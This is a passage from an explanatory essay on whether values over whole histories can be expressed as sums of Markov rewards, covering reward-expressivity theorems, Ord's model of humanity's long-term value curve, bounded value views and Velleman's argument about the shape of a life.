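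Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, the agent works out rewards from its own observations. In the other, a designer who observes more than the agent sends it the rewards. A designer who knows that the canals caused the harvests can reward Earned Rise more than Lucky Rise. But if the agent can't observe the cause, it will receive different rewards for steps that look identical to it, and it may not learn which action led to the higher reward.

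Recent work starts from preferences over full histories and then looks for a smaller state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which a decision-maker can value a future one step at a time, even though their attitudes to time and risk depend on everything that has happened so far. One axiom requires the decision-maker to agree with their future self once the next state is known. The method is more general than a sum of rewards because it can combine the present with the future by rules other than addition.

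### Multipliers on later value

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds a different axiom to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Under this axiom, *memorylessness*, preferences between lotteries over what comes next from a given state don't depend on how that state was reached. Unless the state records the first score, the planner with the rising bonus violates the axiom, because it gambles before a step at 2 but not after.

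Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memoryless preferences lead to a reward and a positive *multiplier* for each step, where the multiplier scales the value of everything afterwards. Utility is therefore not always a plain sum of rewards. The planner who maximises the expected product of welfare scores is an example. If utility is the product minus 1, so that the empty history gets 0, then a step with welfare x has reward x − 1 and multiplier x. For (5, 5), utility is 4 + 5 × 4 = 24, which equals 5 × 5 − 1.

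If people's welfare today is 5, this planner gives everything later five times the weight. Bowling and colleagues don't allow the multiplier γ to exceed 1, but they show that temporal γ-indifference becomes equivalent to memorylessness if γ can be any non-negative number.

To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Memorylessness already prevents the past from changing which of two continuations is better, and additivity also prevents it from changing how much better. The product planner violates additivity, because raising the next score from 1 to 2 adds 5 to the product after a step at 5 and 10 after a step at 10. The logarithm planner satisfies it, although both planners rank all certain futures with positive scores the same way. So an observer who saw only choices between certain futures could not tell whether someone's preferences call for multipliers.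 Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that methods for inferring rewards from behaviour may give poor results unless the person's preferences are additive.

They also describe goal-seeking preferences, which depend only on the start and end states. In chess, a win counts the same whatever moves led to it, whereas in gymnastics the whole performance matters. Each state has a value φ, and the reward for a step is φ at the new state minus φ at the old one. The sum of these rewards telescopes again, and the reward is Markov because the current state contains everything that matters. A future in which society passes through misery on its way to comfort therefore ranks equally with one that reaches the same end state by a comfortable route.

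### Policies that no Markov reward can single out

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways a designer can specify what an agent should do: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures.

An example with two repairs shows why. Each year for two years, a system can repair the pipes in the north or south of a town, and the task is to give each district one repair. The state shows which year it is but not who got the first repair. Let n₁ and s₁ be the rewards for choosing north or south in year 1, and n₂ and s₂ the rewards in year 2. If the two fair policies are both to be optimal, each must reach the highest possible return, M:

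$$n_1 + s_2 = M \qquad s_1 + n_2 = M$$

All four rewards therefore add up to 2M. Repairing the north twice returns n₁ + n₂ and repairing the south twice returns s₁ + s₂, so these two returns also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and the unfair policies are optimal too. If the state in year 2 records which district got the first repair, the designer can reward choosing the other one.

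The task violates temporal γ-indifference, one of the five axioms, because the first repair changes which second repair is better. Abel and colleagues also describe a simpler failure, in which the designer accepts one policy but rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so no reward for what happens can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that policies matter only through the histories they produce.

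Some tasks become expressible if acceptable policies need only rank above unacceptable ones. Suppose the town accepts anything except repairing the south twice. If all three acceptable policies must be equally good, no Markov reward works, by the same arithmetic. But a reward of 1 for each northern repair gives the acceptable policies returns of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. This reward also favors repairing the north twice over the other acceptable policies, a preference the town did not express.

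Abel and colleagues also wrote efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. They tested one on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that failures occur outside contrived cases, but it can't be used to estimate how common they would be in practice, because random sets are a poor guide to what people want from an AI system.

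Abel and Ho's informal summary overstates the theorem. In their summary, every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The original theorem is only that some environments have such a set, and an environment with one state and two actions does not.

### One best policy or a ranking of all of them

How much Markov rewards can express depends on what counts as a task. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a Markov reward always exists if the task is a single policy that chooses a definite action in each state. The designer gives 1 when the agent takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. In the town, a reward for "north in year 1, south in year 2" is easy to write. Writing one is hard only when the reverse order has to be equally good and everything else worse.

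To write a reward this way, the designer must already know the right policy, and the reward ranks the other policies poorly. Suppose a system runs the water supply for ten steps. One version makes a single mistake, poisoning the reservoir, and gets 9 − 1 = 8. Another makes two harmless mistakes and gets 8 − 2 = 6. The reward ranks the perfect policy first, but it ranks the version that poisons the reservoir above the one that makes two harmless mistakes.

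Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to guide choices among imperfect ones. The same standard suits anyone judging whole futures. A planner who compares Earned Rise with Falling needs to know which is better, even if neither is the best future available.

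Even the weaker standard can't always be met when a policy involves chance. Skalse and Abate note that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. This is because if a random mixture of actions has the highest expected return, each action in it must be equally good by itself. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids this by applying the independence axiom only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. An agent can then gain from randomising, which standard reward functions don't allow.

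### Non-linear trade-offs and risk

Designers often start with several rewards, such as one for clean water and one for low cost, and need a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards.

Suppose an agent makes one decision. Action A brings 10 units of water and no savings, while action B brings no water and 10 units of savings. The designer scores each policy by the lower of its two expected amounts. Both actions score 0, but tossing a coin between them scores 5 because it gives an expected 5 units of each. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because the coin toss's expected return would be halfway between those of A and B and so could never beat both. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward also can't reproduce rules that set a minimum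 for water before counting savings, or that give water absolute priority.

Risk aversion raises a similar problem with a single reward. Many people would prefer a policy that reliably returns 5 to one with an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble's expected return is 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference with a concave function, which gives less weight to each further gain. With square roots, the sure 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no other Markov reward can have a return equal to such a function of the original return if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the two returns must rank all endless trajectories in the same way. The new return can differ from the old only in its unit and zero point, so the agent still prefers the gamble.

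A small case shows what forces this. Let γ be 0.5, and let each step carry a reward of 0, 1 or 2. Receiving 1 forever gives a return of 2, and so does receiving 2 once and then 0 forever. Suppose the designer replaces the rewards 0, 1 and 2 with a, b and c. To keep the tie, the new rewards must satisfy

$$2b = c + a$$

So b lies halfway between a and c, just as 1 lies halfway between 0 and 2. Risk aversion requires the step from 1 to 2 to count for less than the step from 0 to 1, and the designer can't make it do so.

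A Markov reward can also represent the square-root rule with no discounting if the state includes the running total. The reward at each step is then the change in the square root of that total, so another unit is worth 1 when the total is 0 but only about 0.05 when it is 99. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents whose state includes a record of this kind, called a stock. Abel and Ho mention that such a record makes it possible to aim for a return within a chosen range.

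Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception that follows the same principle. In a tree-shaped environment, no two paths lead to the same state, so each state reveals the history that led to it. If rewards also stop at the ends of the branches, a designer can transform the return in any way. Skalse and Abate think this helps little, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to another one. That is a strong objection when training a robot to cope with unfamiliar places, but it matters less when comparing a few fully described futures, because the tree is already known.

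Even with memory, some attitudes to risk cannot be captured by adding up rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer ranks policies by the average total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1 and scores 1, so the agent has to remember its first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference and say that a larger state overcomes it.

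This is right if the aim is only to make the best policy optimal. But the full ranking also violates the independence axiom. A sure total of 0 scores 0, a sure total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of the two scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, below both. An expected sum of rewards would put the gamble halfway between them. So no reward function can reproduce this ranking, even one that depends on the whole history.

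Modal tasks depend on what an agent could have done. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any one known environment, some Markov reward gives the right ranking for such a task. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward does so in every environment.

### Outcomes that nothing can outweigh

Some people reject continuity, perhaps because they think no amount of welfare could compensate for even a tiny extra chance of catastrophe, so there is no break-even point. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows what happens to the sum without continuity if memorylessness and the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still hold. Each step then has a list of rewards in order of priority. The agent compares expected totals on the highest priority and looks at the next only to break a tie. The multipliers become matrices, which let lower priorities depend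 on higher ones but not the other way round.

When one outcome is infinitely bad, policies can be ranked with two numbers, one for safety and one for everything else. Suppose one policy has a 1.0 per cent chance of catastrophe and otherwise keeps people at a welfare level of 2, while another has a 1.1 per cent chance and otherwise keeps them at 8. The first policy ranks higher, and it would still rank higher if the second raised welfare to 8,000. Welfare affects the choice only when the risks are exactly equal, which is rare when the probabilities are estimates. A planner who finds this unacceptable has to accept continuity, which means that some finite gain in welfare would justify the extra 0.1 percentage points of risk.

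## Humanity's future as the area under a curve of value

The fullest attempt so far to judge a whole future by adding is *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. The theorems about reward functions start with a ranking and establish whether a sum can represent it. Ord instead assumes that the value of humanity's whole future is a sum over times, then calculates which kinds of change would increase it most.

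Beckstead (2013) had already argued in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that what matters most, in expectation, is the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years. One could represent that course as a path through a space whose dimensions include technology, coordination and wisdom. Ord tracks only value, which lets him compare very different changes on one scale.

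### The curve and its two constraints

Let v(t) be the value of humanity at time t, in units per year. Time 0 is the present and τ is the date when humanity's future ends. The total value V is the area under the curve between those dates, which equals the average height v̄ times the duration:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt = \bar v\,\tau$$

The area under the curve is the undiscounted return with very short steps. Ord calls the curve a trajectory, but it shows only how much value there is at each time, not the states and actions that produce it.

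For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve at each moment is total happiness minus suffering. Someone else could add value for knowledge, art or achievements, or subtract value for inequality among the people alive at that moment, but not for inequality between whole lives, which doesn't occur at a particular time. If achievement counts, the curve for Earned Rise can be higher than the curve for Lucky Rise, even though welfare is the same in both.

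Ord states two main constraints. Value must be at least roughly quantitative, so that adding it makes sense. It must also be separable across time, so that each contribution has a date and the total is the integral over all dates. He measures value on a scale with a meaningful zero to compare futures of different lengths. Other things being equal, a future that lasts a thousand times as long is a thousand times better.

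These constraints allow several views in population ethics, which studies how to compare populations of different sizes. They include the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the critical-level view, which counts only wellbeing above some threshold. If the threshold applies to whole lives, the deduction for each life must be assigned a date, such as the date of death in Broome's version. Ord also allows some person-affecting views, which tie the value of an outcome to its effects on particular people, and views on which each extra person alive at a given time adds less value than the one before.

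Ord can accept a view that adds up the average wellbeing at each time, but not one that averages over everyone who will ever live. Suppose a million people with a wellbeing of 5 could exist next century. Their existence raises the average if everyone else in history averages 3, but lowers it if everyone else averages 8. To judge whether adding them would be good, a planner would have to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Anyone who finds that absurd will think Ord is right to exclude this view. He also excludes views on which extra people add less and less value as the total number who ever live grows, because these too make the value at one time depend on what happens at other times.

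### What a change to the curve is worth

Suppose humanity's future lasts 10,000 years. Its value per year is 1 now, 6 at the end and 5 on average, so its total value V is 50,000.

An *advancement* brings every later stage forward by δt years. To find what it is worth, call the area under the next δt years A, and the area under the rest of the original future B. If the end date stays where it was, the new future skips A, goes through B sooner and has δt years left over. Ord assumes that the curve continues during those years as it would have if humanity had lasted longer. Call that extra area C. The change in value is

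$$(B + C) - (A + B) = C - A \approx (v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta t$$

The approximation treats A and C as narrow rectangles with heights v₀ and v_τ. If value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, each rectangle is accurate to within 5 per cent for an advancement of up to a year. In the example, a one-year advancement replaces a year at value 1 with a year at value 6, so it adds 5.

If the advancement also brings the end forward by a year, there is no C. The new future is just B, and the change is −A, or −1. This could happen if humanity's own technology causes the end, but the sun would burn out on the same date regardless. Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that we know too little about which case we are in, and that this undermines the standard argument for speeding up progress in all areas.

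The subtraction works because B is worth the same whether or not A comes before it. Separability guarantees this, but other ways of valuing futures do not. The earlier planner, who adds 2 points if the last step is higher than the first, values a future of 1, 6, 6 at 15. Skipping the first step and adding another 6 at the end gives 6, 6, 6, which gets no bonus and is worth 18. The improvement is 3, although C − A is 5.

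A *speed-up* makes everything happen faster by a factor s for the rest of the future. With s at 1.01, humanity goes through its original 10,000 years in about 9,901. If the end date is fixed, about 99 years remain, at a value of roughly 6. The average over the compressed part is still 5, so each extra year at 6 replaces a year at the average:

$$\delta V \approx (v_\tau - \bar v)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)\tau$$

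That comes to about 99. If the end moves forward too, people experience every stage for slightly less time, and the future loses 99 years at an average of 5.

Gains and enhancements both change the height of the curve without moving its end date. A *gain* raises the curve by the same amount δv at every time, so it is worth δv × τ. An *enhancement* multiplies the curve's height by a factor m, so it is worth (m − 1)v̄τ.

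| Change | End date fixed | End date moves too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 1 year | 5 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1% | 99 | −495 |
| Permanent gain of 0.01 | 100 | does not arise |
| Enhancement of 1% | 500 | does not arise |

The order partly reflects the sizes chosen, but the formulas also depend on different things. If the future lasted a million years with the same average and final values, the advancement would still be worth 5, while the gain would be worth 10,000 and the enhancement 50,000. Humanity's duration doesn't affect whether a gain is worth more than an enhancement, because τ appears in both formulas and cancels.

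Ord compares these changes with reducing existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Suppose a near-term catastrophe would leave a future worth roughly nothing, and people can raise the chance of avoiding it from 80 to 81 per cent. Expected value rises by 0.01 × 50,000, or 500. The enhancement and the advancement matter only if humanity avoids the catastrophe, which has an 80 per cent chance, so their expected values are 400 and 4.

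All these figures assume that the change would not have happened anyway. Ord doubts that many real changes meet this condition. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only brought it forward. The philosopher William MacAskill is even more sceptical about speed-ups, because he expects value to reach a plateau or a limit on how fast it can grow. An apparent speed-up would then really be an advancement. In the example, a supposed benefit of 99 could shrink to a small multiple of 5.

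MacAskill is more optimistic about enhancements. Later generations might never make an improvement that we fail to make, because they don't want it. For example, if happiness is what matters but people who care only about satisfying preferences control society, they may never change their minds. He also notes that survival affects humanity's duration, τ, while better values affect its average value, v̄, and that the language of existential risk blurs this distinction. The duration will plausibly be either short or vast, but the average value could lie anywhere between the worst possible and the best.

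### How estimation errors add up

An evaluator who compared two 10,000-year futures by estimating the value of every year would need to be extremely accurate. Suppose the estimates for one future are 0.01 too high every year, perhaps because its institutions resemble the evaluator's own. This shifts the comparison by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which is twenty times the value of the one-year advancement. The bias is only 0.2 per cent of the average value, but it changes the estimated total as much as a permanent gain of 0.01 would.

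A bias that affects both futures equally cancels out if they last equally long. But if one lasts 500 years longer, a shared bias of 0.01 per year adds 5 in its favour, which again equals the value of the advancement. So a small error in where zero is set can matter a great deal when an action also changes how long humanity survives.

Independent errors distort the total less, because overestimates in some years offset underestimates in others. Their variances add up, so the typical error in the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each year's estimate is typically off by 0.01, the total over 10,000 years is typically off by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. With independent errors in both futures, the difference between them is typically off by about 1.4, small enough for an advancement worth 5 to stand out. But if the yearly errors are ten times as large, the difference is typically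 off by 14.

Errors about the distant future are unlikely to be independent from year to year. If the evaluator overestimates how much people value privacy, the mistake might last for centuries. Suppose each error lasts a century and then a new, independent one begins. Each century contributes an error of about 1, and a hundred such errors typically add up to 10. That is ten times the total for independent yearly errors and a tenth of the total for a permanent bias.

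Extending the horizon therefore helps with independent errors but not with a permanent bias. The value of a permanent gain grows in proportion to τ, so it eventually exceeds the accumulated independent errors, which grow more slowly. The error from a permanent bias also grows in proportion to τ, so a longer horizon doesn't make the gain any larger relative to it.

Ord acknowledges that without discounting, unreliable assumptions about the long term can largely determine the result of the comparison. He responds that he wants to study long-term effects, so discounting them away would defeat the purpose. His formulas also avoid much of the problem, because the value of an advancement depends only on A and C. B appears in both futures, so any mistake about it cancels.

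However, that requires B to be the same in both. If the advancement also makes people permanently worse off by 0.01 a year, it is worth 5 − 100 = −95. Ord says real attempts to advance progress would move some areas forward more than others. Because such side effects can grow with the length of the future, he thinks they could dominate the long-term value of progress. The simple formula may therefore leave out the largest term in decisions about actual technologies.

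### When a benefit occurs

To draw the curve, an evaluator has to decide when each benefit occurs. This issue came up in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, one of the discussions that followed after Ord posted the chapter online in July 2023. A commenter asked why the curve covers humanity and not all sentient beings. Ord replied that he wants to count animals, but that it is hard to do so without confusing the value of an event with the value of its consequences.

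Ord's example is a stable utopia that people establish in 100 years. If each event gets credit for everything it causes, the utopia's entire value falls in or just before year 100. Ord instead dates value to when people enjoy it, so the curve rises in year 100 and stays high. If the utopia adds 2 units a year for 900 years, the first method produces a spike of 1,800 and the second a long plateau 2 units high. The totals are the same without discounting, but discounting would reduce the plateau's total more because most of its value comes later.

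The date assigned to value also matters for Ord's formulas, which use the height of the curve at particular moments. Suppose a decision this year will add 1 unit to each of the next 10,000 years. If the evaluator dates all of that value to this year, an advancement that skips the year appears to lose 10,000 units. But the advancement is supposed to give people everything the decision leads to, only sooner. Dating value to when people enjoy it avoids this mistake.

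One way to include animals is to let the curve show humanity's effects on the value of all beings at each time. Ord points out that, awkwardly, this curve might not stay at zero after humans die out. If humans had permanently damaged the oceans, for example, the loss to marine animals would continue, and τ would no longer mark the end of the calculation. He prefers a curve that falls to zero at extinction because it is easier to analyse, but says this is no reason to ignore effects on others. MacAskill has a related worry that if AI systems that don't share human goals replaced humanity, they might create value or suffering that a curve for humanity would miss.

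Storage causes another difficulty, because a civilisation might collect energy early and use it much later, when it can do more with it. MacAskill observes that if value comes from a fixed stock of resources, living through the future faster doesn't reduce the total, even if the end comes sooner. The loss in the table would then be zero rather than Ord's 495, which assumes that each year of existence produces value of its own.

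Ord treats dating and separability as a single constraint, but a value can have a date without being separable, so dating every benefit is not enough to justify treating the years separately. For example, each of the history-dependent rewards that Bowling and colleagues construct has a definite date but can depend on everything before it. Similarly, a planner could date the value of the canals to the harvests they make possible and still need to know who dug them to assess that value.

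### Value functions over whole futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, start with whole futures instead of moments. They assume that preferences between gambles on futures satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Any other future has value p if it is as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction.

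This procedure does not require a sum over times. Someone could give Earned Rise a value of 0.4 and Lucky Rise 0.3 without deciding when the extra 0.1 occurred. But the evaluator must judge each future as a whole, and few people could say with confidence whether ten thousand years of history are worth a 30 or a 40 per cent chance of the best alternative. The research organisation Forethought, which published the essay in its *Better Futures* series, also describes the assumption that all prospects are comparable as very substantive.

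Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask how the greatest achievable value grows with resources, including space, time and matter. On a linear view, twice the resources allow twice the value. They claim that, at large enough scales, a view is linear if and only if it is separable in resources, meaning that each parcel of space and time contributes independently to the total. If identical parcels each contribute the same amount whatever happens elsewhere, doubling their number doubles the total. If doubling their number doesn't double the total, what a parcel contributes must depend on the others.

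The claim depends on defining value through gambles. Suppose the value of a future is the square root of the total over all parcels. This ranks futures that involve no risk just as the total does. Now suppose one parcel can have either 4 units for sure or an even chance of 0 or 10. If the other parcels contain nothing, the sure option has a value of 2 and the gamble has an expected value of about 1.58. If they contain 100 units, the gamble is better, at about 10.24 against 10.20. The better choice for one parcel therefore depends on the others, even though the ranking of risk-free futures is still separable.

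Linear views also don't imply that value adds up year by year. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the most efficient use of resources might be anything from a brief experience of bliss to a planet that lasts for an epoch. If the smallest independent parcel of value is a planet with its entire history, the order of events within that history can matter to any degree, and the value of a million such planets would still be a sum. Ord's framework is therefore stricter than linear views about time but less strict about scale, because it allows extra people at the same time to have diminishing value. A linear view rules this out once the numbers are large enough.

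### When one flaw spoils the whole

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a single serious flaw could remove most of the value of an otherwise wonderful future. In their example, a society of happy and free clones might fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. Their toy model treats the value of a future as the product of several factors. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

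In the model, a future's value is the product of five independent random factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Forethought gives a value of about 0.48 for the best feasible future, taken here as the one at the 99.9th percentile. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, only about 7 per cent of the best feasible value.

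Much of this result comes from the assumption of independence. If all five factors always had the same score, perhaps because wise societies get everything right together, the future at the 75th percentile would have 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, of the best feasible value. Real factors probably lie somewhere between independence and perfect correlation, and the model gives no reason to favour either extreme.

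The factors are features such as happiness and freedom, not periods of time, so the model doesn't settle whether value adds up over time. Suppose a future has two eras and only these two factors matter. In an alternating future, people are happy but unfree in the first era and free but unhappy in the second. In a balanced future, they are moderately happy and moderately free throughout.

| | Alternating | Balanced |
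|---|---|---|
| Happiness in each era | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Freedom in each era | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Multiply within each era, then add | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Average each factor over time, then multiply | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Only the first method fits Ord's curve, because it makes the value of each era depend only on that era. Under the second method, the value of freedom in the second era depends on how happy people were in the first era. The first method seems closer to the intuition behind the model, since freedom does little for the people of the first era if it arrives after they are dead.

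### Bounded views that behave like linear ones

Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so on a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. On the same view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system. Many people find this fanatical and conclude that value must have an upper bound.

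An upper bound on value may make less difference than hoped. Let x be the total amount of good in the universe and let its value be x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the universe is otherwise empty, 1 unit of good from humanity adds 0.5 and 10 units add about 0.91, less than twice as much. Now suppose alien civilisations already account for a million units. Humanity's 10 units then add about 9.9999 times as much value as 1 unit would, because humanity can affect only a short, almost straight stretch of the curve. Someone with this bounded view would therefore make nearly the same choices about humanity's resources as someone with a linear view.

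To avoid this, a view could apply the bound only to the difference humanity makes. It must then combine goods and bads in some way. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the bound. Separate aggregation applies a bound to each and then subtracts. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. The formula x/(x + 1) gives these values:

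| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 9 | 5 |
| Joint aggregation | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Separate aggregation | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |

Joint aggregation differs from the plain total only in how it treats risk, so the two always agree about which future is better when all outcomes are certain. Separate aggregation can disagree with the plain total even about certain futures, and it also violates separability over times. For example, if the rest of the future is empty, a century with 5 units of good and 1 of bad is worth 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33, so it is better than an empty century. If the rest of the future contains 5 units of good, adding the same century lowers the total value from 0.83 to 0.41.

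Moorhouse and MacAskill find both versions hard to accept. With separate aggregation, a civilisation that settled every star it could reach might be less than half as good as the best feasible future because it devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to something bad. With joint aggregation, a million galaxies of good and a million of bad could cancel exactly, and adding one utopia around a single star would then turn a worthless future into a mostly great one. They regard separate aggregation as perhaps the least implausible bounded view. If so, the best bounded view is the one that departs furthest from a sum over times. They still consider linear views more plausible than some other unbounded views.

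### A society's value and its past

*No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a great future to sailing to an island. When Tremlett (2026) invited questions for Moorhouse in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, one reader replied that society is more like a ship moving through better and worse regions of the sea. Moorhouse agreed that the island comparison could mislead, partly because the value of the expedition might depend on the route. He said that a society's value at a given time might depend on its history, or that value over time might not be separable.

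An evaluator can still add up values that depend on history, but Ord's formulas would no longer be reliable, because a change to the early years could alter what the later years are worth. A preference for steadiness seems to require that some value belong to no particular time, and the curve would leave that value out.

How much this matters for linear views depends on how far back history affects a society's value. If that value depends only on the previous few centuries, periods of many thousands of years might still contribute almost independently to the total. But if it depends on everything that has happened since the beginning, the smallest independent period is the whole future, so there are no separate contributions to add up.

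## Order, narrative and coherence in a whole life

Ord's curve leaves out any value that belongs to a stretch of time as a whole and to none of its moments. Philosophers have argued about such value mostly in the case of a single human life, where one person lives through every step. Much of the argument responds to David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time*, first published in 1991. Velleman distinguishes momentary welfare, which is how well someone fares at a time, from lifetime welfare, which is how good the life is for them as a whole.

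### A life that rises and a life that falls

Velleman describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, then reaches success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through a disastrous midlife into a miserable old age. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two such lives can contain equal momentary welfare, with each moment in one matched by an equally good moment in the other.
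2. The rising life is better for the person who lives it.
3. If lifetime welfare were the sum of momentary welfare, the two lives would be equally good.
4. So lifetime welfare is not that sum.

The third premise is simple arithmetic, so critics challenge the first two. They also disagree about what "momentary welfare" covers, and much of the dispute depends on that.

Velleman thinks his argument needs only that a reasonable person could hold premise 2, because adding up welfare would rule the premise out before anyone had looked at the lives. That doesn't seem to be enough, since a correct theory can rule out judgements that reasonable people hold. The argument needs people who still accept premise 2 after hearing the case against it.

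One objection is that anyone who prefers the rising life is tacitly assuming that misery in old age is worse than misery in childhood, which would violate premise 1. Velleman doubts this. He thinks most people, if asked for a reason, would simply say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. But people can be wrong about where their preferences come from, and they tend to judge past episodes largely by their peak and their end.

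He also appeals to how we read biographies. If lifetime welfare were a sum, every happy year would permanently raise the lowest total the life could end with. Yet nobody who has read the opening chapters thinks the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". But a sum still leaves much open after childhood. If each year scores from 0 to 10 and a life lasts eighty years, fifteen perfect years secure 150 points, and the other sixty-five can add anything from 0 to 650. The sum does, however, rule out the possibility that later events could make the early years count for nothing.

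### Slope and meaning

The two lives differ in their slope and in how their events are connected, and either difference could make premise 2 true. The philosopher Michael Slote had earlier compared a politician who reaches high office after long obscurity with one who holds the same office young, then loses it permanently. He expected most people to think the first more fortunate, and concluded that good things count for more when they come late.

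A rule like Slote's can still be a sum over times, with larger weights on later scores. Multiplying each score by its step number gave Earned Rise 60 and Falling 40. But under any such rule, a high enough start makes up for a fall. With the same weights, a slide through 10, 9, 8 and 7 totals 80, more than the climb from 2 to 8. Velleman suspects that no amount of happiness before or after could compensate for some bad turns in a life. If so, there is no break-even point, and the continuity axiom fails for lives as it does for people who think that nothing can outweigh a catastrophe.

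Velleman also doubts that timing matters by itself. Suppose the politician knows only that his life will include ten years of success, and he can choose to have them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman expects him to be indifferent unless he learns that the later success would complete a long rise or that the earlier success would come before a collapse.

Even the full curve of welfare leaves out how the events in a life relate to each other. If the politician's hard years ended with a lottery win and early retirement instead of an election victory, and he fared just as well from then on, the curve would be the same. But the lottery win would make his earlier struggles irrelevant instead of rewarding them as the election victory would have.

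Velleman's fullest example is a marriage. In one life, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce and the person remarries happily. In the other, the ten unhappy years lead to happiness with the same partner. The person is equally well off at each moment in both lives, but in the first sees the ten years as a loss and in the second sees them as the foundation of later happiness. Velleman judges the second life better because its early efforts led to the later happiness.

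Velleman thinks the second life is better, and not only because it fulfils an old desire to make the marriage work. He asks us to suppose that the person also had an equally strong wish to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each life then fulfils one desire and frustrates the other, and Velleman still prefers the life in which the effort succeeded.

On this view, later events change what the ten years contribute to the life without changing how bad they were at the time. This claim concerns a history feature, whereas Slote's concerns a pattern feature that anyone can check from the scores. The philosophers John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter hold that two people who fare equally well at every time have equally good lives, which would make Earned Rise and Lucky Rise tie. Velleman denies this, and thinks that no formula applied to the scores in order, however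 elaborate, could give the value of a life.

His explanation is that we judge momentary welfare within a narrow context. We assess someone's finances without asking about their emotional state, and vice versa, so we can't add the two assessments to find how well the person is doing overall. Likewise, we assess a year of someone's life without asking how it interacts with the years around it. This shows how a sum could go wrong, but not that it does, because two things assessed separately may not interact.

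### What an upward slope is a sign of

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, accepts that people are right to find something good about a life that improves over time, but denies that the improvement is good in itself. Of the five explanations he compares, two are fairly deflating: a decline is painful to live through, or people simply want their lives to improve. He grants that both may be true, but imagines a man who falls from fame to prison, never dwells on having been better off and has no wish about the shape of his life. The downfall still seems to make his life worse.

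Two other explanations are that good things count for more when they come later, and that gaining is good in itself while losing is bad in itself. Both imply that an upward slope always counts in a life's favour. Dorsey offers cases against this. In one, a weekend starts with a football party on Friday and continues with a hangover, while another weekend starts with a hangover and ends with an equally good party on Sunday. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer the second. The case is not decisive, because someone who thinks losses are bad in themselves can reply that the loss over a weekend is very small.

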